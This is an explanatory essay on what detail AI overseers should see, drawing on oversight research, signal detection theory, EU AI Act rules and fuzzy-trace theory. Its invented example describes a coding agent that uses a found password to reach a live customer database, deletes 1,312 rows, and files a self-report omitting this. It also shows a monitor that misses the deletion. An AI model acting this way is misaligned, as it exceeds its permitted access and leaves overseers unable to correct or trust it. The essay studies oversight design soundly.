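# How much detail human overseers of AI systems should be shown

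## What do overseers of AI systems see, and what must they do with it?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. By this definition, oversight works if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, likewise calls oversight effective only where human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, so a person who simply approves every output meets neither standard.

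An overseer is a person who must notice, judge and if necessary stop or correct what an AI system does. Overseers rarely see everything the system did. This is most obvious with AI agents, programs built on language models that plan and carry out a task in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a running agent generates: written reasoning, choices of tools, the arguments it passes to them, plans, exchanges with other modules, and the content itself. All of this comes faster than a person can review it, so designers have to select what to show, and overseers get scores, alerts, explanations, step lists and reports. Overseers skim when they are shown too much, but a selection that is too sparse may lack the fact that would have made them intervene. How much to show depends first on who the overseer is.

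### Three overseers

A developer who gives a coding agent a task must accept, repair or reject the code changes it returns. Developers are well placed to judge these changes because they know the task, can open every file and can run the program, but they often don't check the work thoroughly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One would check a few functions without reading the rest of the code, and another looked at the agent's work only when something failed to run. In the experiment that followed, 36 people checked a coding agent's solutions to Python tasks. They readily found defects that caused a visible failure but often missed defects that passed the automatic checks, while remaining confident. Agents also ask for permission as they work, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who approve many requests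 in a row stop paying attention to them.

An analyst watching a dashboard is responsible for thousands of sessions they took no part in. The dashboard shows counts, scores and alerts from a monitor, an AI model or classifier that reads another system's activity and flags some of it for people. The analyst must choose which sessions to open, then decide for each whether to close it, stop the agent or escalate it. Mistakes in choosing sessions are harder to correct, because nobody may ever look at the ones left unopened.

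The analyst sends an escalation report, which takes a problem to someone with more authority and less time, such as an executive or a public official. This reader can withdraw a product, pay for repairs or, where the law requires it, inform a regulator. The reader usually can't check the statements in the report and acts on the gist, the bottom-line meaning a person takes from information.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish layers of oversight that loosely fit these three people. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs, as when a radiologist amends an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people review many cases together, for instance to see whether a model's performance is drifting, and this leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight means enforcing rules and contracts. The developer does real-time oversight, the analyst does some real-time and some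 systemic oversight, and the executive may have to answer for all of it.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a research seminar held in 2025, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access (being able to find out what is going on), causal power (being able to change it), self-control, and fitting intentions (meaning to do the job). More detail can directly help only with epistemic access, so no display makes an overseer effective by itself.

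### One event, from log to report

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow invoicing report. The agent finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to connect to the live customer database instead of the test copy. It then deletes 1,312 rows that look like duplicates, after which the report runs fast.

The software surrounding the agent, not the agent itself, keeps the log of the agent's actions. Here the log has 240 lines, which include the exact command, the time to the second, the address of the database and the number of rows deleted. It does not include the reason for the deletion. It also does not identify the address as that of the live database, so a reader has to know this already. The contents of the deleted rows are missing too, unless somebody configured the software to save them.

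The developer can also open the trace, which shows the agent's steps, reasoning and screenshots for a person to check. It condenses the log's 240 lines into 30 steps, leaves out the address, and adds the agent's stated reason, that duplicates were slowing the query down. The trace is easier to read than the log but is weaker evidence. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Accuracy* that such a trace is a narrative of due diligence and need not reflect what the model did.

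The agent then writes its self-report, a closing message about what it did. It says that the report runs in two seconds, that duplicate records are gone and that all tests pass. Each statement may be true, but the agent doesn't mention the password or the live database, and "duplicate records" now sounds like routine cleanup.

The monitor bases its alert on the log, not the self-report. It puts one row on the analyst's dashboard: credential use outside the task, score 0.81, 14:07. This brings back the password but omits the deletion, because the monitor's category does not cover deletions. The row also does not show how many sessions with such a score turn out to be harmless.

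The analyst opens the session, revokes the password and writes to an executive that an AI coding agent gained unauthorised access to a live customer database, that the access is closed, and that there is no known effect on customers. This message is better for an executive than 240 lines of log because it puts the consequence first and includes what the analyst has done. But it omits the 1,312 rows and leaves unclear whether anyone checked for effects on customers. The executive needs both facts to decide whether to inform customers.

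### Four meanings of "more detail"

Suppose the executive now asks for more detail next time. The team could respond in four quite different ways.

Overseers could be shown more items, such as all sessions instead of only the flagged ones, or all 30 steps instead of the five that changed something. Reading them would take longer, and the item that matters would be harder to find.

A monitor's report could give more precise figures, such as 0.8137 instead of 0.81 or "high". This takes almost no extra space, but it suggests a precision that the monitor may not have.

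Overseers could also see more of the agent's process, meaning its reasoning, its discarded plans and the checks it claims to have made. This material can expose a bad assumption, but it can also reassure them about a check that never took place.

Finally, the team could add drill-downs, which are links from a summary to the evidence behind it. Here, the words "duplicate records" would link to the log line with the address and the row count. These links take up little room until opened, but they help only if overseers use them.

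A display can have plenty of one of these and little of another. The agent could have doubled the length of its self-report without mentioning the live database, whereas a single link would have led the developer to it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a compliance dashboard that collects every complaint about prices in one panel. The panel shows the full text of each complaint but no longer shows which restaurant it concerns. In their experiment, AI models had to approve or reject restaurant recommendations based on customer reviews. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant, a stated reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections was that a review could not be connected to a restaurant. Adding the name eliminated this reason and sharply reduced wrongful rejections. The result shows that one missing link can matter even when all the text is present, but the overseers in this test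 were language models, so it needs further testing before it can be applied to people.

### Catching more faults, or just rejecting more

Comparing two displays by the number of faults reviewers catch is misleading, as a second invented example shows. A reviewer checks 100 outputs, 20 faulty and 80 sound, with display A, and a comparable set with the more detailed display B.

| | Display A | Display B |
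|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs rejected (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 80) | 8 | 28 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 86 | 70 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.67 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.38 | −0.45 |

B looks like progress, with four more faults caught. Signal detection theory, a body of work from psychology, separates two explanations for such a change. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faulty work from sound work. The criterion is how much suspicion the person needs before rejecting something. With H for the share of faulty outputs rejected and F for the share of sound outputs rejected, the usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

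d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes about −1.28. For display A, H is 70% and F is 10%, so d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. For display B, H is 90% and F is 35%, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.39, or about 1.7. A higher d′ means the overseer is better at telling faulty work from sound work, and a lower c means the overseer is more inclined to reject work of either kind.

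B has therefore made the reviewer more suspicious of both good and bad work without helping the reviewer tell them apart. An instruction to reject when in doubt would have had much the same effect, since a reviewer with A's sensitivity and B's criterion would reject about 18 faulty and 26 sound outputs. A display that improved discrimination might instead lead the reviewer to reject 18 faulty and 8 sound outputs, for a d′ of about 2.6.

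More suspicion can still be the right choice. B catches four more faults but wrongly rejects 20 more sound outputs, which is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than five times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. But the organisation should then choose the stricter standard openly, not adopt it by accident with a new screen. The formulas also assume that the evidence for faulty and for sound work is equally spread out, and with only 20 faulty outputs, the difference between 1.7 and 1.8 is too small to be meaningful.

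Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this way of thinking to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Later experiments have found shifts in the criterion without any change in accuracy. In Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than those who had no help. Their criterion (c) was 0.19 lower, or 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion.

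In a test by Chen and colleagues, AI overseers became more likely to reject recommendations as the trace grew longer and included more claimed checks. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two of the five models hardly changed their behaviour. Error detection stayed above 99% across all five. The evidence of each error was always on the screen, so the test does not measure how well overseers detect errors that a trace conceals.

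### Automation bias

People who work with automated systems tend to rely too much on the output and discount information that contradicts it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias. It produces errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they adopt wrong output without examining it. A problem in a session that no analyst opens because it raised no alert is missed through omission. Overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, is an error of commission. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured overreliance among 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images first alone and, after a two-week break, with AI predictions. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong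 advice overturned a correct judgement. In an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. People also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A display that only warns people against trusting the AI could lead them to reject even more correct advice.

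### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets information and oversight requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's official text of *Article 13* sets out what the provider must tell the deployer. A system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information". These must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks and the measures for human oversight. Where relevant, they must also help deployers to interpret the output and to collect, store and interpret the logs. Making the instructions more complete can make them less concise, and the article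 does not specify which requirement takes priority.

Article 14 concerns the overseers themselves. According to the European Commission's official text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
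- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

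None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law signed on 8 July 2026, sets the dates from which Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply: 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

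The AI Act leaves the amount of detail on an overseer's screen largely to the provider. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at TU Dresden, notes in the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues that the Act contains few specifications on technical design. She explains that the provider determines suitable oversight measures, and the deployer must find people with the competence, training and authority to carry them out. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this focus on providers because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even an overseer who knows about automation bias can miss the deletion of 1,312 rows if the screen does not show it.

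## Do people judge better from the gist than from exact figures?

In the invented example, the analyst's message to the executive reduced 240 lines of log to the gist that an AI agent had got into a customer database without permission. According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, competent adults make most of their decisions this way. They rely mainly on what the information means to them, even when they remember the exact figures and can calculate with them. If that is right, an analyst who sees a score of 0.81 needs to know above all whether 0.81 is alarming. Many experiments on risky choices support the theory. Few have tested it directly on people judging an automated system's output, and the most relevant one found a small benefit along with a drawback.

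### Fuzzy-trace theory

Reyna (2018) explains in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* that people form several mental representations of the same information at once. The verbatim representation preserves the exact words and numbers, while gist representations capture what the information means to the person in that situation. An analyst may store both "0.81" and "high for this kind of agent".

People form the gist and their memory of the exact wording separately from the same input, and one can be good while the other is poor. *A new intuitionism* (Reyna, 2012) reviews findings in which worse memory for exact details went together with better reasoning.

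Gists differ in precision. A categorical gist usually separates some from none, and an ordinal gist separates less from more. Suppose an analyst has time to open only one of two sessions. If one agent used no passwords and the other used three, the categorical gist is enough. If the agents used three and forty, both counts fall under "some", so the analyst needs the ordinal gist. The analyst needs the exact figures to choose between a short session with forty passwords and a long one with fifty-five.

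Reyna's central prediction is that most adults rely on the simplest gist that separates the options, then apply a value they already hold, such as "saving lives is good". But when exact figures favour a different option, they weaken people's preference for the option the gist favours, by an amount that depends partly on people's skill with numbers.

The Allais paradox shows how people move from one level to the next. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, although the gamble is worth $1.39 million on average. But most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Making both choices is inconsistent, because the second problem is just the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options.

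According to Reyna, people read the certain million as "some money" and the gamble as "some money or none", so the categorical gist favours the certain million. In the other problem, both options mean "some money or none", so people need the ordinal gist, in which $5 million is clearly more than $1 million, while 10% and 11% are about the same.

### The disease problem

Psychologists have studied these ideas mostly with a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. In it, a disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities adopt one of two programmes. Some participants read the programmes' outcomes as lives saved, and others read them as deaths.

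| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die |
| Average result of either option | 200 live, 400 die | 200 live, 400 die |
| Categorical gist | Some saved, against some or none saved | Some die, against some or none die |
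| Usual choice | Sure option | Gamble |

Anyone who went by the averages would have no reason to prefer either option or to switch when the wording changes. Psychologists call the reversal a framing effect. In fuzzy-trace theory, it comes from the categorical gist. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, people take the sure option because saving some people is better than saving none. When they are described as deaths, people gamble because nobody dying is better than some people dying. The ordinal gist favors neither option, because a higher chance of a smaller result roughly balances a lower chance of a larger one.

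An overseer could face the same choice after an agent has deleted data. A rollback might be certain to restore a third of the rows, while a repair might have a one-third chance of restoring them all. The overseer's decision could then depend on whether the screen shows how many rows would be restored or how many would be lost.

Tversky and Kahneman had a different explanation, prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life saved or lost affects them a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 deaths for certain.

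Researchers can test the two theories against each other by deleting part of the gamble. Under prospect theory, deleting "2/3 chance that none are saved" should not change people's choices, because an outcome of zero adds nothing to the gamble's value. Under fuzzy-trace theory, deleting those words should remove the effect, because no option would then contain "none", and keeping only those words in the gamble should strengthen the effect.

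The most recent large test is DeKay (2026), *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, in which 1,697 US adults each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Each person saw only one kind of wording. The table shows how many of the choices were for the gamble.

| Wording of the options | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference |
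|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 48% | +24 points |
| Gamble without its "none" part | 37% | 30% | −7 points |
| Gamble with only its "none" part | 11% | 82% | +71 points |
| Both options described completely | 25% | 35% | +10 points |

The two deletions changed the effect as Reyna and Brainerd would expect. Reyna's 2012 review also reports that framing effects grow when researchers remove all the numbers from the problem, which is hard to explain if people are mainly weighing numbers.

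### Rival explanations

Other researchers accept that the wording matters but explain its effect differently. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) points out that the sure option is only partly described. "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers both outcomes.

Some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200 people will be saved". The sure option is then better on average than the gamble, so choosing it is rational. Reading the loss wording as "at least 400 people will die" makes the sure option worse than the gamble. Reyna rejects this idea, known as the lower-bounding hypothesis, as a full explanation. *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who interpreted the two wordings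 as equivalent still showed the effect.

According to the explicated valence account, people choose by whether each option's description contains good news, bad news or both. "200 people will be saved" is all good news and the gamble is mixed, so people prefer the sure option. "400 people will die" is all bad news, so they prefer the mixed gamble. The account also predicts the results of the two deletions. If the gamble mentions only the chance that 600 are saved, both options are all good news and the preference for the sure option disappears. If it mentions only the chance that none are saved, the gamble is all bad news and that preference grows.

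The last row of DeKay's table is a problem for all of these accounts. Both options stated how many people would be saved and how many would not, so no gap remained and both mixed good and bad news. Fuzzy-trace theory also predicts no framing effect here, because the categorical comparisons cancel out. People still gambled more often with the loss wording, by 10 percentage points, although earlier studies, most of them small, had usually found no effect.

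DeKay could account for this remainder only by assuming that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". DeKay estimated the size of this adjustment from the same data, so the good fit is less impressive, although the adjusted model also did well in two older samples. DeKay thinks theories of framing should rely less on sharp categories and more on degrees. But categories, an idea from fuzzy-trace theory, still provided most of the explanation in nearly all the models.

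The figures matter more than the dispute when designing a display. Stating both parts of a split reduced the framing effect from 24 points to 10 but did not remove it. A dashboard that reports that a monitor cleared 400 of 600 sessions should therefore also show what happened to the other 200. It should use the same wording every time, because analysts may otherwise treat identical cases differently.

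The disease problem cannot show whether people who rely on gist judge well, because neither option is correct. Reyna (2018) argues that they do, citing behaviour outside the laboratory. In one study, 30% of the adolescents who agreed that no risk is better than some risk, but not that less risk is better than more risk, had started having sex early, compared with 61% of those who agreed only with the second statement. This is weak evidence that the gist made them careful, because cautious teenagers may be more likely to agree with cautious statements. Reyna also cites a randomised experiment in which a course on risk reduced the risks that adolescents said they took. This is better evidence, but it does not support leaving the figures out, because the course taught the objective risks along with their gist.

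### Why a short message may contain no gist

A gist is an interpretation, and a short message may contain none, so overseers need more than shorter messages. In the invented example, the monitor's one-row alert about credential use is very short and leaves nearly all the interpretation to the analyst. A longer message could explain that agents of this kind almost never need a password and that this one used a password to reach live customer data, which makes clear why the session matters. This fits *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions* (2025), which describes gist as the integrated meaning of information and not as a mental shortcut.

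Getting the gist often takes knowledge that the figures do not include. *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, gives the example of three models that sort cases into two equally common classes. The first is 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss. The second is about 27% accurate, which looks even worse to a novice, but an expert sees that the model has learned something, because reversing its answers would make them right about 73% of the time. An expert would also find the third model's result too good to be true and look for an error. Rounding the figures would not have helped the novice judge any of these models.

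Either the overseer or the author of the summary has to supply such knowledge, and either can get the gist wrong. Reyna (2018) describes physicians who prescribe antibiotics for infections that are probably viral, although they know that antibiotics do not work against viruses. They reason that a very sick patient might get better with the drug and has little to lose by taking it. This gist leaves out the side effects and the harm to later patients when bacteria become resistant. Reyna proposes giving physicians a different gist of the same choice, that forgoing the drug avoids needless side effects and harm to others.

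Whoever writes the gist can therefore steer the decision without changing any facts. This is a particular problem when the writer is the system being overseen. For example, "Duplicate records are gone" in the coding agent's self-report is a misleading gist. Exact figures are a safeguard here because an overseer can check the gist against them.

### What experience does to judgement

Experienced analysts should be better at getting the gist, which is one reason to have them oversee AI systems. But fuzzy-trace theory implies that experience also leads to some errors. When researchers show young children the odds with spinners and toy prizes, the children choose roughly according to the average result. Framing effects appear as children grow up, because they rely more on gist. If experience in a job continues this development, experts should show larger framing effects than novices.

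Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, tested this with US intelligence officers, college students and college graduates. All three groups made 30 risky choices, with options worded as gains or losses. The officers showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The college graduates were generally as biased as the students, sometimes more so, but less biased than the officers. When the researchers altered the problems based on their theory, the students looked as biased as the officers. This supports the explanation that the officers relied more on gist.

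The result is limited evidence. The study tested 36 officers, all from one unnamed federal agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*. Officers differ from students in more than experience, and the comparison with older adults addresses only some of these differences. The problems were hypothetical choices about risk and did not involve intelligence reports. The study does not show that the officers were worse at their work. According to *The Psychologist*, Reyna's team concluded that growing experience improves performance overall but has predictable pitfalls.

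The 2025 study by Reyna and colleagues is much larger and includes professionals who work with numbers every day. Each of the 259 certified public accountants and 648 students received one problem about a disease and one about business. Both groups showed framing effects and the Allais paradox. The accountants did no better on the business problem, where their training might have protected them. High scorers on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people override a tempting but wrong answer, also showed clear framing effects.

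The accountants made similar choices to the students, which suggests that expertise does not protect people from framing, though the study does not confirm that it makes them more susceptible. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its most experienced analysts will correct for a one-sided alert. If those analysts are also more confident, as the intelligence officers were, colleagues may be less inclined to question them.

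### Interpretation and explanation of AI output

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, applies fuzzy-trace theory to AI. Broniatowski distinguishes explanation from interpretation, which computer scientists often treat as the same thing. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals so that the user can decide what to do.

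His example is a car's check-engine light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver needs to take the car to a mechanic. The explanation is useful to a mechanic but not to most drivers. Similarly, the developer of a monitor needs to know which line of the log triggered an alert to correct false alarms, whereas an analyst needs to know whether to open the session.

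Broniatowski concludes from this that an interpretable system should provide "no more detail than necessary to make a consequential decision", and that the information it provides should relate to the system's purpose. This rule is useful for deciding what to show on an overseer's screen. A figure can move behind a link if no possible value of it would change what the overseer does.

But designers have to know the decision in advance, and in the invented example the monitor's designers had not planned for a deletion. Overseers are there partly to notice what designers did not foresee, and nobody can say beforehand which details they will need for that.

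Another of Broniatowski's examples shows the same limit. A weather model gives a 6.1342% chance of rain. A layperson takes this to mean essentially no chance of rain and goes to the beach. A person who knows both meteorology and data science looks at the terms in the model's equations, recognises an approaching cold front and makes other plans. The expert has the better gist because they could examine how the model produced the figure. Such detail can therefore correct the judgement of an overseer who knows how to use it, even if it is useless to others.

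Broniatowski's report reviews the psychological literature and does not test the rule, but an earlier pilot study examined the distinction behind it. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski asked data scientists and experts in other subjects to try prototypes that build machine-learning models automatically. Of the 86 people they recruited, 43 completed at least one test and the evaluation. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, found that making sense of the results and being able to explain how the system produced them were separate aspects of the users' experience.

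That sample is very small for a factor analysis of 39 combined questionnaire items. The two aspects correlated at only 0.33 in the pilot but at 0.74 in the larger experiment that followed, although the questionnaires were not identical. People who feel they understand what an output means therefore often feel they understand where it came from. The two kinds of understanding differ in principle, but an organisation that asks overseers how well they understand a system may have trouble telling them apart.

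### An experiment with a "bottom line"

Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, then tested whether a gist helps people judge a system's output. They used Information Tracer, an online tool that tracks how a web link spreads on social media. People use it to investigate whether the link is part of a coordinated misinformation campaign, in which a few people or automated accounts make a message seem widely supported.

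The tool might report, for instance, that the most active 10% of accounts made 52.37% of an article's shares. A person who does not know what is normal would learn little from this exact figure. The gist is that the percentage is suspiciously high.

The experiment ran in the summer of 2021 with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid online tasks. Of the 240 people who completed the survey, 17 failed an attention check and 18 did not complete the tutorial, which left 205. The tutorial, which everyone received, explained how the tool computes its metrics. A randomly selected group also received a section titled "The Bottom Line", which explained what the metrics indicate about coordination.

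The breakout score reflects how many platforms a link has spread to. The basic tutorial explained how many interactions count as spreading. The bottom line added that most links score 1 or lower and that a high score might indicate a campaign, because a link on more platforms reaches more people who can be manipulated. It also compared an ordinary case, in which the most active 10% of users posted 18% of the tweets, with a suspicious one, in which they posted 33%.

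Each participant then used the tool to examine one of three links. All three led to articles with misinformation about COVID-19, so the only question was whether anyone had coordinated their spread.

| | Not coordinated | Possibly coordinated | Definitely coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout score | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average tweets per user | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Tweets from the most active 10% of users | 11.11% | 16.78% | 19.51% |

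The "definitely coordinated" link was above average on all three metrics, and the "not coordinated" link was at or below average on all three. The "possibly coordinated" link was far above average on the breakout score only. Participants rated eight statements, such as "This URL is part of a coordinated misinformation campaign", from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged these answers into one rating.

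The bottom line doubled the gap between the uncoordinated link and each of the other two:

| Difference in average rating between | Basic tutorial only | With the bottom line |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated and ambiguous link | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| Uncoordinated and coordinated link | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| Ambiguous and coordinated link | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The researchers tested this by measuring the interaction between tutorial and link among the 205 participants, F(2,199) = 3.74, p = 0.03. F compares the variation explained by the interaction with the variation among people in the same group. If the tutorial made no difference to the gaps between links, an F at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. The result also held when the researchers took into account whether participants had read the figures correctly, and when they took into account numeracy, cognitive reflection and work experience.

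The bottom line had close to zero overall effect on the ratings, F(1,199) = 0.35, so it did not make people more suspicious in general. The average rating fell by 0.57 for the uncoordinated link and rose by 0.43 for the ambiguous link and 0.44 for the coordinated one. This looks more like people getting better at telling the links apart than a change in how readily they became suspicious, although the experiment cannot properly separate the two because each person rated only one link.

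The effect is small. The interaction accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain, compared with 24% for the choice of link. None of the changes for the three individual links was statistically significant. The experiment gives some evidence that the links' ratings moved apart, but it does not establish how much any one link's ratings changed.

### The ambiguous link

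The last row of the table shows a drawback of the bottom line. People who had read it rated the ambiguous link almost as high as the definitely coordinated one. They were no better at telling the two apart than people who had not read it, and they were more inclined to call the ambiguous link part of a campaign. Gleaves and Broniatowski regard this as consistent with fuzzy-trace theory. People sorted the links into those with some signs of a campaign and those with none, and the ambiguous link had one strong sign.

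The tutorial's text probably contributed to this. Its bottom line, as Gleaves and Broniatowski reproduce it, lists signs that a link may be part of a campaign but does not explain what to conclude when one metric is high and the others are ordinary. A reader who looks for the simplest category therefore finds "suspicious" and "not suspicious", but none for mixed evidence.

How much this matters depends on what the overseer does next. An analyst who only decides which links to investigate should treat the ambiguous link like the coordinated one, because both deserve a closer look. An official who removes posts or publicly accuses someone of running a campaign must distinguish "possibly" from "definitely". For such decisions, the gist needs a third category, such as "mixed signs, not enough to act on". The experiment did not test whether adding one would help.

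### What the experiment can support

Participants who were given the bottom line also had the whole basic tutorial and all the figures in the tool, so the experiment compared exact figures plus gist with exact figures alone. It supports adding an interpretation to a display, but it provides no evidence for removing the figures.

The group shown the bottom line also had more to read, and the researchers could not measure how long people spent reading. They argue that tiredness cannot explain why the other group did worse, since its text was shorter. That argument is convincing, but the longer text may have helped in other ways, for instance by drawing attention to the three relevant metrics a second time.

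A more serious problem is that the bottom line contained new facts. The basic tutorial deliberately left out why the designers had chosen these metrics and how to interpret them. The tool showed average values for comparison, but participants had to guess that a spread across many platforms might point to a campaign. They may have judged better with the bottom line because they knew more. To isolate the effect of gist, researchers would have to give another group the same facts as exact statistics.

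Gleaves and Broniatowski classified the links by the tool's own metrics and had no independent proof of who had coordinated what. The bottom line brought people's ratings closer to those metrics, which is an improvement if the metrics are good. If they are misleading, it would lead people to the wrong conclusion more reliably, and an overseer's job includes noticing when a system's metrics are misleading. The study also used only one link in each category, so something about the three articles themselves may have influenced the ratings.

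The participants were also not trained overseers. Those who reported more experience in data science rated their own numerical ability higher but scored lower on the test of it, and they misread more of the tool's figures. Gleaves and Broniatowski think this may be a sign of overconfidence and suggest repeating the experiment with computer scientists and with journalists who cover misinformation.

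The tutorial did not significantly change how well people thought they could make sense of the tool's results. Overseers' impressions are therefore a poor way to test whether a bottom line works. An organisation would do better to give overseers cases with known answers, including ambiguous ones, and compare their decisions with and without the bottom line.

### A planned test with physicians

In their slides, Broniatowski and colleagues describe a follow-up that would come closer to real oversight. Medical students, residents and senior physicians would decide whether to give antibiotics to emergency patients with respiratory infections. One patient is a 39-year-old woman with nine days of cough, fever and chills. A simple statistical model predicts whether the infection is viral or possibly bacterial.

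Participants first receive either a verbatim explanation of the model, a gist from a computer scientist's perspective or a gist from a clinician's perspective. A control group works without the model. Each participant then judges eight patients. The cases vary in what the medical guideline, the physicians' usual gist and the model would each recommend, so the study can show which one participants follow when the recommendations differ.

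The researchers expect experienced physicians to rely on gist and to be less influenced by the model. They expect people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model more often, even when it is wrong. The experiment with Information Tracer could not test this overreliance because it treated the tool's metrics as correct. The slides present only the design and hypotheses, and list a pilot among the next steps.

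## How could showing less ever help an overseer?

A summary can help an overseer more than the full log only because of the overseer's limits, such as too little time or not knowing what the figures usually mean. A statistical theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s implies that a summary made from a log can never be more useful than the log to a reader who makes perfect use of both.

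### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used the word "experiment" for any source of information whose output depends partly on chance and partly on a fact the decision-maker does not know. For an overseer, that fact could be whether a session is faulty, and the log and the summary are two experiments. One experiment is a garbling of another if someone could produce its output from the other's output alone, by dropping, merging or randomly altering parts of it. So a summary that a language model writes from the log alone is a garbling of the log.

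*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the theorem as three conditions that are equivalent. Applied to a log and its summary, they are:

- the summary is a garbling of the log;
- any strategy open to a reader of the summary is also open to a reader of the log;
- every ideal reader does at least as well with the log, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever each mistake would cost them.

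An ideal reader knows how common each fault is and how it shows up in logs, calculates without error, and reads at no cost.

It is easy to see why the log must be at least as good. Suppose an analyst has a rule for acting on summaries, such as stopping the agent whenever the word "password" appears. With the log in hand, the analyst could write the summary, apply the same rule and get the same result. They could then look for a better rule that uses the rest of the log. If X is the log, g(X) the summary, θ the unknown fact, d a rule for acting and u the payoff, then on average

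max E[u(d(X), θ)] ≥ max E[u(d(g(X)), θ)]

where each side takes the best available rule. Every rule on the right is also available on the left.

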